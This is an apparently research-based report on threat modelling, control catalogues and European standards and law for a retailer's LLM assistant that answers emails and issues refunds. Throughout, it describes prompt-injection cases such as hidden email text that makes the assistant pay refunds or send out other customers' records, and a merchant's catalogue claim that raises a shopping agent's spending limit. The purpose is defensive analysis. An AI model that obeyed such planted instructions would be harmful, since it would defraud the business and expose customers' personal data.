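| Hidden instructions make the assistant issue refunds | Elevation of privilege | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
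| Someone forges a customer's address and asks about that customer's orders | Spoofing | 1, 6 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| A thief uses the vendor's stolen key to read the order records directly | Spoofing | 4 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| The retailer can't show which text led to a disputed refund | Repudiation | 5 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Long or numerous emails run up the model bill and delay replies | Denial of service | 1, 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

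These scores are rough judgments, and one detail of the design can change them. If the refund tool pays only to the card that paid for the order, an outsider has to buy something first and can get back no more than the price. W3C recommends checking assumptions like this one by asking what would happen if they were false. Similarly, *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to LLM systems, raises the severity score of an attack that wastes a model's computing time when the attack is moved to a setting where the attacker needs no special privileges.

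OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) offers a more formal way to score threats. It starts with a score from CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 severity scale for software flaws. It then scores ten features of the agent, such as autonomy, memory and tool use, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each and adds them up. The final score is the average of these two numbers, multiplied by one factor for how well proven the attack is and another for any safeguards in place. Aviv and colleagues applied AIVSS to an attack that plants misleading text where a shopping agent will read it. The flaw scored 8.3 on CVSS, and the agent's features added up to 6.5. The attack existed only as a demonstration, which set the first factor at 0.97, and there were no safeguards to lower the score further. The final score was therefore (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2, just inside the "high" band.

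Eight other raters scored samples of the same threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the original band. This shows that people can apply the method consistently, but it doesn't show that the scores predict harm. Because of the averaging, a conventional flaw with a severity of 9 and only 2 points for agent features scores 5.3, or "medium", so a stolen key could rank below a trick that does less damage.

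### Do different methods find the same threats?

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests three threat-modeling methods on a real system rather like the retailer's. A small German company uses the system, which relies partly on LLMs, to read customers' emails and attachments and write market reports. One method adapts STRIDE, another starts from attacks on data, models and inputs, and the third, ThreatFinderAI, is a software tool that draws on ATLAS and OWASP material. The researchers compared the results with OWASP's 2025 list. Nine of the list's ten categories applied to the system.

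The STRIDE-based method found threats in three of the nine categories and missed prompt injection. The other two methods each found threats in four categories, including prompt injection. None of the three found any threats under supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, leakage of the system's instructions, or misinformation.

The comparison covered only one system, and the researchers counted only clear matches, which may have lowered the totals. Excessive agency may also have been less obvious in the company's system because it writes reports and doesn't pay out money. Even so, an analyst who used only one of these methods on the retailer's assistant could miss this risk, which OWASP now ranks third. Seven of the company's developers preferred ThreatFinderAI, but they had only read a summary of the results and had not used the methods.

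Aviv and colleagues compared STRIDE with MAESTRO. They first used MAESTRO to compile a catalogue of 48 threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules that lets AI agents shop and pay on people's behalf. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses an LLM to carry out a STRIDE analysis, once on each of five versions of the system. It produced 124 threats, all of which matched something in the catalogue. It fully covered 19 of the 48 catalogued threats, partly covered 13 and missed 16. It did worst on failures of accountability, where it missed four of seven, and best on false claims of authority, where it missed one of nine.

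The comparison somewhat favours MAESTRO because the researchers wrote the catalogue used as the benchmark. Another LLM judged the matches, and the researchers rechecked the matches it reported but not the misses. Two outside experts confirmed, though, that the 16 missed threats were real and distinct. The study used an automated form of STRIDE, and a human analyst might have found more threats.

A much broader comparison is less reliable. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's work on agents scored highest, at 65.3%, and threats from unpredictable model behaviour had the weakest coverage. However, a generative AI drafted the threats, and one certified professional did the initial review. The percentages are also hard to interpret because they seem to be average scores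 on a scale from 1 to 3, divided by 3, in which case a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%.

The first two studies give the retailer reasonable grounds for using more than one aid. STRIDE ensures that someone looks at every crossing, and the lists of AI threats include some that STRIDE's six types don't bring to mind.

### Where threat modelling falls short for AI

An analyst can define valid input for most software. If order numbers always have eight digits, the program can reject anything else. No such rule exists for a customer's email, so the first row of the table covers an unlimited number of possible messages.

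The analyst can avoid part of this problem by starting from what the assistant can do. It can only search, issue a refund or reply, so any harm has to come through one of those three actions, however the attacker words the email. The analyst can therefore assume that the model will do the worst thing its tools allow. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's LLM list, makes a similar assumption in OWASP's announcement and, like David C, wants firm limits around the model. But this assumption treats every threat that passes through the model as equally likely, so the ranking depends on damage alone unless someone measures how often the attacks succeed.

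A model's correct behaviour is also hard to specify. Suppose the vendor instructs the assistant to be generous when a parcel is late. A customer who lies about a late parcel may get the same refund as an attacker who hides instructions in white text, and the assistant's behaviour doesn't show whether it was fooled or being helpful.

Aviv and colleagues demonstrated a related problem on a test system. A user asks a shopping agent for a camera costing at most $50. A dishonest merchant claims in its catalogue that checkout may require a limit of $80. An update has loosened the agent's rule for flagging such changes, so the agent passes the higher limit on for approval without a warning. The user approves it and the merchant charges $80. Every digital signature in the transaction is valid. One of the researchers' remedies is a check in ordinary code that rejects any limit above the user's own,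 though nobody can write such a check for an instruction like "be generous".

Finally, a data-flow diagram shows the paths that the designer expected, but an agent chooses its next step as it runs. Three possible actions allow 243 different sequences of five steps, and twenty actions allow 3.2 million, without counting the different things the agent might ask each tool to do. A sequence can be harmful even if every step in it is permitted, as when the assistant searches the records and then replies to a stranger. The diagram also becomes incomplete when the agent gets new tools. If the vendor later lets the assistant change delivery addresses, a hidden instruction could send other people's parcels to a thief, which none of the eight rows in the table covers.

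## How are AI control catalogues built from older ones?

Once the vendor has ranked the threats to its assistant, it would normally choose safeguards against them from a catalogue. The main catalogues are older than assistants of this kind, and their publishers have adapted them in different ways. NIST is leaving SP 800-53 as it is and writing overlays that adjust it to AI. The Cloud Security Alliance has added controls to its Cloud Controls Matrix and published the result as a separate catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix (AICM). CIS has kept its general safeguards and explained how to apply them to AI. OWASP has written new requirements for AI in the format of its older standard for web applications.

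### NIST's overlays

The overlays grew out of a workshop in April 2025. Comments that NIST (2025) summarised for the participants included "Existing frameworks should be extended" and, more bluntly, "Don't re-invent wheel". That August NIST published a concept paper for a set of overlays on SP 800-53, and NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* credits the workshop with the idea. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the five situations that the overlays will cover:

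- an organisation uses generative AI, such as an assistant built on an LLM
- an organisation uses predictive AI, for example to screen CVs or decide who gets credit
- an organisation uses a single AI agent
- an organisation uses several agents that work together
- a developer builds AI models

NIST intends organisations to combine overlays when a system fits more than one description. The retailer's assistant would need the overlay for generative AI and the one for single agents.

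Neither of those is available yet. NIST planned to issue drafts of an overview and the predictive AI overlay by the end of June 2026, release the other drafts during 2026 and 2027, and finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. On 20 October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the concept paper and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay from January, so the first drafts seem to be late.

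On the same day, NIST changed the project's name from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). An executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The project still covers the same systems, including software that screens CVs. NIST did not alter the documents it had already issued, so anyone looking for the project's documents has to search under both names.

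### How one control gets into an overlay

In its annotated outline (2026), a discussion draft, NIST starts with the attacks in AI 100-2, its classification of attacks on AI, and looks for controls in SP 800-53 that would counter them. It then marks the controls that an organisation should already have, assuming it has applied the moderate baseline. Finally, it tailors each control to the particular use of AI.

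RA-5 (vulnerability monitoring and scanning), for example, requires an organisation to check its systems regularly for known flaws. It is in the moderate baseline, so the organisation should already be scanning its ordinary software. The outline includes it because an AI system adds new things to scan.

SP 800-53 lets each organisation decide how often to scan. The outline narrows this choice. The organisation should scan when it puts the system into use, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals it sets from its own risk assessment. A discussion lists parts of an AI system that existing scans may not cover, such as machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, and model files. The entry ends with the codes of two attacks in AI 100-2, so that readers can look up what the control is meant to counter.

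The second of those scanning times is a useful addition, because a company that scans every quarter could otherwise run a new model for almost three months before checking it. But such a scan finds known flaws in software, so it probably wouldn't reveal that a new model follows hidden instructions in an email.

The outline works through 11 controls in this way. It fills in a blank only for RA-5, gives the other ten only a discussion, and doesn't reword any of the controls. For least privilege (AC-6), the discussion extends the control to AI agents and other software that acts under its own identity. It suggests giving each training pipeline and each service that runs a model a separate identity, and restricting each identity to specific data. The retailer's vendor could apply this advice now by giving the assistant its own account for the order records instead of having it share one with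 other programs.

NIST lists almost 50 further candidates, from input validation to automatic voltage controls for power equipment, and asks readers whether it should add controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

The assumption that organisations already apply the moderate baseline could cause problems outside government. Because of it, an overlay can include an extension of a control without the control itself. A private company that has never applied a baseline would have to add the missing controls first. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption and has asked for alternatives.

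### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST has a second AI project, based on its Cybersecurity Framework. The Framework is a list of outcomes that an organisation should achieve, grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An outcome is more general than a control. For example, a company could achieve the outcome "only authorised people can read the order records" through several controls. A profile sets priorities among the outcomes for a particular situation.

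NIST released the preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (NIST IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) in December 2025. The profile has three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting the AI systems an organisation uses, "Defend" covers using AI to improve its defences, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. For the retailer, Secure includes stopping hidden instructions from reaching the refund tool, Defend includes using AI to sort security alerts, and Thwart includes preparing staff for more convincing fraudulent emails.

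Of the Profile's focus areas, only Secure overlaps much with the overlays. Megas and colleagues describe the overlays as more practical than the Profile because they help an organisation choose and customise particular controls. A security manager might use the Profile to set the year's priorities and an overlay to decide what the engineers should build.

The public could comment on the draft until the end of January 2026. NIST reports that the themes of a workshop that month included the need for consistent terms and whether the Profile would remain stable over time. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. The project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, now uses the new name and lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The next version will be the first full public draft.

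### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance has moved faster, publishing its AI Controls Matrix (AICM) in July 2025 with 243 control objectives. Version 1.1 followed in June 2026 with 247 in 18 domains. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) states that the AICM contains everything in the current Cloud Controls Matrix. The one entirely new domain, Model Security, has been in the matrix since version 1.0 and has 13 controls on matters such as poisoning and the protection of model weights. Some older domains also have new controls for AI.

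The catalogue is a spreadsheet. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) names five attributes that it records for every control:

- **Control type** separates the controls that are specific to AI from those that also apply to ordinary cloud services.
- **Applicability and ownership** gives the companies that must act on the control, out of five roles such as model provider and AI customer.
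- **Architectural relevance** gives the parts of the technical system that the control concerns.
- **Lifecycle relevance** gives the stages at which it applies, from preparing a model to retiring it.
- **Threat category** gives the kinds of threat that it addresses, such as data poisoning or the disclosure of sensitive data.

The vendor could use these columns to find, for example, every control owned by an application provider that addresses sensitive data disclosure. NIST's outline also records lifecycle stages and attacks for each control, but it has no field for which company in a supply chain should act.

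The new controls vary in how much they require. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) gives the full text of AIS-11 as "Establish security boundaries for agents." It then advises more specifically that the provider should set each agent's boundaries according to its role and the sensitivity of the data, test them with staged attacks, and perhaps plant decoys to detect attempts to cross the boundaries. AIS-10 requires providers to "validate, filter, modify or block" harmful output as necessary.

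AIS-15, prompt differentiation, is more doubtful. It requires mechanisms that let the model "clearly distinguish" a user's instructions from data and from the system's own instructions. If David C is right that an LLM has nowhere to keep instructions separate from data, no company can fully meet this requirement. The guidelines suggest putting marker strings around each part of the prompt and automatically checking that they are there, but the model may still follow the hidden paragraph in the customer's email. The guidelines also recommend testing with hostile inputs, which would give the vendor much better evidence than the marker check.

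The advice on filtering is less useful. The shared guidance for checking inputs and for checking outputs is almost identical apart from the words "input" and "output", and most of it covers policies, approvals, document templates and training. A vendor that wants to know which replies its filter should block will have to work that out from its own threat model.

### What the mapping figures count

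CSA has compared the AICM with five other documents. For each AICM control, it judged whether the other document covers it completely (no gap), partly, or not at all (full gap). Bregkou gives the results:

| Document | What it is | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 | A German government catalogue for AI services in the cloud | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An international standard for managing AI | 145 | 97 | 5 |
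| AIUC-1 | A certification standard for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | The European Union's law on AI | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, with its supplement on generative AI | Voluntary guidance on AI risks in general | 18 | 119 | 110 |

These numbers measure how much of the AICM each document covers, not how much of each document the AICM covers. If all four safeguards on one list also appear on a list of ten, the shorter list covers 40% of the longer one, even though the longer one covers all of the shorter one.

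A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 can therefore conclude that the standard fully covers 145 of the AICM's 247 controls and may leave it more to do on the other 102. It can't conclude that following the AICM would take it 59% of the way to meeting ISO/IEC 42001. Similarly, the 50 controls for the EU AI Act don't mean that a company using the AICM meets a fifth of its duties under the Act. To find that out, someone would have to check whether an AICM control satisfies each duty in the Act.

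The low scores are also less serious than they look. Bregkou explains that the EU AI Act and NIST's framework leave infrastructure security to other documents. The AICM has many controls on data centres, encryption keys and staff computers, so a document that doesn't cover those subjects will have many gaps.

Bregkou also gives each document a star rating for its alignment with the AICM, which depends more on CSA's judgment than on the number of gaps. AIUC-1 gets four stars out of five despite 104 full gaps, while the EU AI Act gets three with 85, because AIUC-1 deliberately leaves 97 of its 104 to ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, the older security schemes that cloud providers already use. The remaining seven include prompt differentiation. This is a reasonable way to judge a specialised standard, but CSA made the comparison itself and offers certification against its own matrix, so the counts deserve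 more weight than the stars.

### CIS's companion guides

CIS has changed the least. Besides its configuration benchmarks, it publishes the CIS Controls, a prioritised set of general security practices, now in version 8.1. On 20 April 2026 it released three guides to applying them to AI, one each for LLMs, agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI applications to outside tools. If the vendor had connected its search and refund tools to the assistant through MCP, all three guides would be relevant.

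The Center for Internet Security's announcement *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence Release New AI Security Companion Guides* (2026) says that security teams can protect AI systems "without adopting a new framework". The guides keep the existing safeguards and interpret them for AI systems. For example, a company that keeps an inventory of its user accounts would need to add the account that its AI assistant uses to search order records.

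The Center for Internet Security's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) covers the layer where an agent plans and calls tools. CIS says that some of its controls apply to agents unchanged, while other parts of an agent need "new patterns".

Two security companies, Astrix and Cequence, wrote the guides with CIS. Astrix specialises in securing agents and the access keys that programs use, and Cequence in controlling what AI systems can reach through applications and their interfaces. Each company contributed advice on the problems its own business addresses, so the space a subject gets in the guides may not reflect how dangerous it is. The advice can still be right. For example, a thief with the vendor's access key could read the order records.

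### OWASP's verification standard

OWASP's Top 10 lists identify risks for developers to worry about but give auditors little to check, so OWASP wrote the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS). It follows the format of OWASP's standard for web applications, in which every requirement must be verifiable. According to OWASP, version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, including one on agents and another on the Model Context Protocol (MCP). AISVS leaves governance and risk assessment to other frameworks.

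Requirement C9.4.3 reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A tester can ask the vendor for the schedule and compare it with the date the vendor last replaced the agent's access key. This is far easier to check than whether the vendor has established security boundaries for the agent. However, the requirement sets no maximum time between replacements, so a vendor that replaces the key every ten years could pass.

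The standard has three levels. Level 1 is for every AI application, level 2 is for systems that serve customers or process personal data, and level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure. The assistant serves customers and processes personal data, so level 2 applies to it.

Other requirements for agents in Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* include limits on how much an agent may do in one run, human approval for actions with serious consequences, and a way to shut the agent down. The software should also check the output of tools connected through MCP for hidden instructions before adding it to the prompt. The vendor could apply this check to the gift messages and delivery notes that enter the prompt with the order records.

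Beard, who works for LRQA, a company that sells security testing, goes a little too far in claiming that the standard is making AI security "measurable". OWASP's own notes on the requirements record open research questions and rate the maturity of the tools for checking compliance. The value of a requirement to screen text for hidden instructions, for instance, depends on how well the screening works.

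### Choosing controls for the assistant

Three threats from the retailer's table show how much the choice between SP 800-53 and the AICM matters. Because NIST hasn't published its overlays for generative AI and agents, the vendor itself would have to tailor SP 800-53, with some help from the predictive AI outline.

| Threat | Controls from SP 800-53 | Controls from the AICM |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions make the assistant send out other customers' records | Least privilege (AC-6), information output filtering (SI-15) | Agent boundaries (AIS-11), output validation (AIS-10), prompt differentiation (AIS-15) |
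| Hidden instructions make the assistant issue refunds | Least privilege (AC-6), information input validation (SI-10) | Agent boundaries (AIS-11), output validation (AIS-10) |
| The developer replaces the model, and the new one obeys emails that the old one ignored | Impact analyses (CM-4), vulnerability scanning (RA-5) | Bill of materials (STA-09), terms of service agreements (STA-11) |

AC-6 would lead the vendor to guard against the leak of records by limiting what the search tool can return, for example to orders that belong to the address that sent the email. A hidden request for all of last week's orders would then return nothing useful, although someone who forged a customer's address could still ask about that customer. The guidance on AIS-11 leads to the same limit, because it restricts each agent to the information it needs. SI-15 and AIS-10 both suggest a final check of the reply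 for names and addresses from other people's orders. SP 800-53 has no close equivalent of AIS-15, and CSA's guidelines refer readers to SI-10, which covers input validation in general.

The vendor can treat the model's refund request as untrusted input to the refund tool, as SI-10 suggests. Ordinary code would check that the order exists and belongs to the sender, and that the refund is no larger than the price. AIS-10 leads to the same checks because the request is also the model's output.

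The AICM also has a sandboxing control, AIS-13, but it would not help much here. A sandbox keeps a tool away from systems it has no reason to touch, and the refund tool is meant to pay out money.

OWASP's standard is more specific than either catalogue on this threat. It requires human approval, which the vendor could apply by having an employee confirm any refund over $50. *AI セキュリティコントロールインベントリ (AI Security Controls Inventory)*, a Japanese translation of the standard's list of controls that apparently predates version 1.0, also includes authorising each action according to the tool, the request details and the data involved. The application has to enforce these rules so that the model's output can't bypass them. This is very close to David C's recommendation to set limits in ordinary code.

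The two catalogues differ more on replacing the model. CM-4 requires an organisation to analyse the effects of a change, and NIST's outline extends this analysis to the model's behaviour, because even a minor configuration change can alter that behaviour significantly. The vendor could respond to a new model by sending it all the malicious emails that the old one had ignored, but only if it knows that the developer has changed the model. NIST's outline so far lists only two of SP 800-53's supply-chain controls, which cover where components come from and whether they are genuine.

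The AICM addresses this problem more directly. STA-09 calls for a bill of materials, a list of a service's components that includes the version of each model. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* advises customers to ask for a new list after every major update. STA-11 requires service agreements to include a process for managing changes, and the guidelines suggest that this process cover advance notice and a way to return to the previous version. The vendor could take these terms from the AICM and the analysis from SP 800-53.

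A competent engineer working from either catalogue would write much the same code to handle the leak and the refunds. Most of the detail would come from the vendor's threat model, because neither catalogue mentions refunds or which customer an order belongs to.

### Duplication and reuse

If two catalogues lead to the same code, it is fair to ask why the industry needs both, along with the guides from CIS and the standard from OWASP. In *MERIDIAN*, Tora (2026) says security teams "do not lack guidance", lists seven sources, including the AICM, NIST's risk framework and OWASP's Top 10, and then proposes 17 controls of his own. The white paper is self-published and promotes his framework, so it is weak evidence of what security teams think.

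The publishers' own output supports the complaint better than Tora does. When OWASP announced an Agent Control Standard in September 2026, it already had two Top 10 lists that apply to agents and a chapter on agents in its verification standard. NIST, which already has a framework for AI risk, is writing the Profile and the overlays at the same time.

Duplication between catalogues can create extra work for vendors. The limit on the assistant's search tool helps to satisfy AC-6 in SP 800-53 and AIS-11 in the AICM, and would also count towards the access controls in the CIS Controls and AISVS. If four of the vendor's customers each prefer a different document, the vendor may have to describe the same few lines of code four times. Mappings between documents reduce this work, but they go out of date. CSA's comparison with AIUC-1, for example, applies to the edition from the second quarter of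 2026. OWASP warns that its requirement numbers may change between versions and asks people to cite the version with the number.

Most of these publishers try to limit the duplication by building on the catalogues organisations already use. NIST argues that the security of an AI system is closely tied to that of the computers it runs on, and that many organisations already know how to select and assess controls from SP 800-53. CSA makes a similar case to users of the Cloud Controls Matrix. The argument is convincing for most of the retailer's system, which consists of ordinary accounts, databases and code. A completely new catalogue would have to repeat the existing controls on these. A company should therefore usually extend the catalogue it already uses and borrow from another only to fill a particular gap, as with the AICM's contract terms.

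Reuse is riskier for the model itself, because an old control can seem to fit when it doesn't. For SI-3(8), a control on detecting unauthorised commands, NIST's outline suggests checking incoming data for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This is sensible for a predictive system that reads sensor data, because a temperature reading should never contain a command. But the hidden paragraph in the retailer's email is ordinary English, and it might differ from a genuine request only in who wrote it. David C warned that people would treat prompt injection like SQL injection. If NIST repeats the outline's advice in its overlay for generative AI, a vendor could install such a filter and record the control as implemented, and the email would still get through.

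## What do official standards and laws require, and of whom?

The retailer's vendor has to use these catalogues only if a contract or a law requires it. Europe now has an official standard for AI security that assigns duties to roles. It covers most of the companies behind the assistant, but following it is voluntary. The EU AI Act makes some security duties compulsory, but its cybersecurity requirements for AI systems apply only to uses that it classes as high-risk, and the assistant isn't one of them.

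### A baseline for each role

ETSI, one of three European standards organisations recognised by the EU, adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, on 8 December 2025. The standard covers AI that organisations intend to deploy, including generative AI, but not systems that academics build only for research. It has 13 principles, arranged by the phases of a system's life.

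| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of AI threats<br>2. Design for security as well as function and performance<br>3. Evaluate threats and manage risks<br>4. Enable human responsibility |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets<br>6. Secure the infrastructure<br>7. Secure the supply chain<br>8. Document data, models and prompts<br>9. Test and evaluate |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities |
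| Maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations<br>12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

The principles contain 72 provisions, most of which name the role that has to act. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy or maintain one, for themselves or as a service to other organisations. Data custodians control data permissions and integrity. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system, and only one provision gives them a duty, to protect sensitive data. The last group, affected entities, seems to mean outsiders whom the system affects, though the definition describes them as "not directly affected".

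One company can have several roles. The company that trained the model is a developer. The vendor is both a developer, because it built the assistant, and a system operator, because it runs the assistant for the retailer. The retailer is the data custodian for the order records and probably a second system operator, since it deploys the assistant in its own business. ETSI gives the cloud platform no role of its own and only recommends that developers and system operators make sure their contracts with cloud companies support compliance.

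ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A company that claims to meet the standard must follow every applicable "shall" but can decline a "should". Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and the other 23 contain only "should".

Under provision 5.1.2-7, a developer or operator that works with an external provider "shall" carry out a due diligence assessment and "should" ensure that the provider follows the standard. A vendor that uses another company's model must therefore investigate that company, but it can use the model and still conform even if it finds that the company ignores the standard.

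Provision 5.2.3-4 requires system operators to tell end-users before they update a model. This relates to one of the threats in the retailer's table, a new model that follows instructions in emails that the old one ignored. The vendor can give this notice if it chooses the update, but the developer may replace the model on its own initiative. Developers must notify operators of security updates. For other changes, provision 5.4.1-3 recommends but does not require that developers help operators evaluate them. For example, developers could give operators early access to the new version, which would give the vendor time to test it.

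The standard is stricter about known weaknesses. When developers can't resolve a threat, they must tell operators, who must tell end-users. If David C is right that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, this duty applies to every developer of a language model. But prompt injection appears only in the standard's introduction, and none of the 72 provisions mentions agents by name.

### How a British code became a European standard

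The standard goes back to guidelines that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in November 2023 with its American counterpart and other partners. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed them, according to the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. The government then drafted a voluntary code based on the guidelines and proposed submitting it to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. It received 123 responses, and 80% of respondents supported the plan, according to its *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*. The government published the final version, *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, on 31 January 2025.

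ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, that April and published an implementation guide in May. The guide's worked cases include a company's customer service chatbot, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), so the vendor would do well to start there. After a three-month approval procedure, with comments from the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries, the specification became a European standard, EN 304 223. National bodies therefore had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

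The April version of ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) listed 21 outside documents as necessary for applying it, including an outdated NIST draft and a beta version of an OpenAI policy. The upgraded version, EN 304 223, lists the same documents only as background reading.

An assessor would also need TS 104 216, which is meant to explain how to evaluate a system against the provisions. It was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article from the British trade association techUK. ETSI's *TC SAI*, the responsible committee's page, features four documents but not TS 104 216, so the document may still be unfinished. techUK also expected the British government to update its code soon to match the new standard.

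### International guidance on attacks

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats specific to AI systems, on 14 October 2026. It applies to organisations of any type or size that develop or use such systems (ISO/IEC, 2026). It aims to explain the consequences of these threats and how to detect and mitigate them. A company therefore can't breach it in the way it can breach a "shall" requirement in EN 304 223, and one that wants a certificate would look to ISO/IEC 42001 instead.

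The standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. It spends about a page on each, describing the attack, its potential effects, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps the attacks to assets and to stages of the system's life. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a specialist's commentary, criticizes the standard for largely disregarding accidents, design flaws and insiders, and for considering threats to the system's owner more than threats to users and third parties. Both gaps matter to the retailer, because a developer that replaces the model isn't attacking anyone, and a leak would harm the retailer's customers most.

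### The AI Act's duty for high-risk systems

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as machinery, or is itself such a product. A system is also high-risk if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, credit scoring and border control. The retailer's assistant answers customers' emails and pays small refunds, which fits neither category, so it would not count as high-risk.

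The Act's categories depend on a system's purpose and the product it belongs to, not on how much damage an attacker could do with its permissions, such as sending a stranger the addresses of many customers. For a leak of customer records, the more important European law is the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires the retailer, and any company that processes the records for it, to take security measures appropriate to the risk.

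Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, safeguards must include measures against poisoned training data, poisoned model components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Prompt injection isn't on the list, but hiding an instruction in an email is plainly an attempt by an outsider to change the system's output.

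The Act doesn't define "appropriate" for any particular system. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two recognised European standards organisations, is writing more detailed standards to support the Act. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. If the European Commission accepts the finished standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that providers who follow it meet the parts of Article 15 it covers.

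EN 304 223 does not have this effect. The Estonian standards body's entry for it, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. ETSI, which publishes the standard, could give readers a different impression, because it describes the standard as "positioned to support implementation" of the Act's cybersecurity provisions and has published a mapping between the two. A provider could use EN 304 223 to prepare for Article 15, but would still have to show compliance separately.

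Providers of high-risk AI systems have more time to comply than the Act originally allowed. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Requirements for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Requirements for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had proposed a delay because the supporting standards were late.

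### When the retailer becomes a provider

The Act puts the duties of Article 15 on the provider, which is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A company that uses the system in its work is a deployer. Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and monitoring the system's operation. The Act's roles overlap with those in ETSI's standard but aren't the same.

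| Company | Role in EN 304 223 | Role in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Developer | Provider of a general-purpose model |
| Cloud platform | None of its own | None of its own as a host |
| Software vendor | Developer and system operator | Provider of the AI system |
| Retailer | Data custodian, probably also system operator | Deployer |

Under Article 25, a customer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. It also takes them over if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. ETSI's statement that operators can become providers "if they make changes to the system" is a simplification, because most changes don't have this effect.

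The retailer would probably want to put its own name on the assistant, and doing so wouldn't trigger Article 25 because the assistant isn't high-risk. Letting the assistant change delivery addresses would create a risk of theft, but it wouldn't trigger Article 25 either, because the assistant's purpose would still be customer support.

If the retailer starts using the assistant to judge which customers can afford to pay in instalments, the system becomes high-risk, because assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the Act's list. Because the retailer changed the purpose, it becomes the provider and has to meet Article 15 from December 2027. It would need to show, for example, that a customer couldn't get credit by hiding an instruction in an email.

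The vendor would then have to give the retailer information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A careful vendor will put this prohibition in its terms. A retailer that overlooks it could become legally responsible for the security of software it can't inspect.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components and services. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. In the credit example, the retailer would need one with the vendor. The Act requires no such agreement for the ordinary support assistant, so the vendor and the retailer can settle these matters by contract or leave them open.

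### What the model's developer must tell the vendor

Article 53 applies whether or not the assistant is high-risk. It covers providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The model behind the assistant is almost certainly a general-purpose model. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that intend to build the models into their own systems. Models released under open-source licences are mostly exempt. Developers of the most capable models have further security duties, which are detailed in an EU code of practice.

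The documentation must help the vendor to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet its own legal obligations. An annex to the Act sets the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable uses, the technical means of connecting it to other software, the format and maximum size of inputs, and information about the training data.

These would help the vendor build the assistant, but only partly help secure it. The annex doesn't require the developer to report how often the model follows hidden instructions. The vendor could argue that this tendency is one of the limitations it needs to understand, but the developer could reply that a general warning is enough. Sharing test findings with system operators would be more useful here, but ETSI again only recommends that developers do this.

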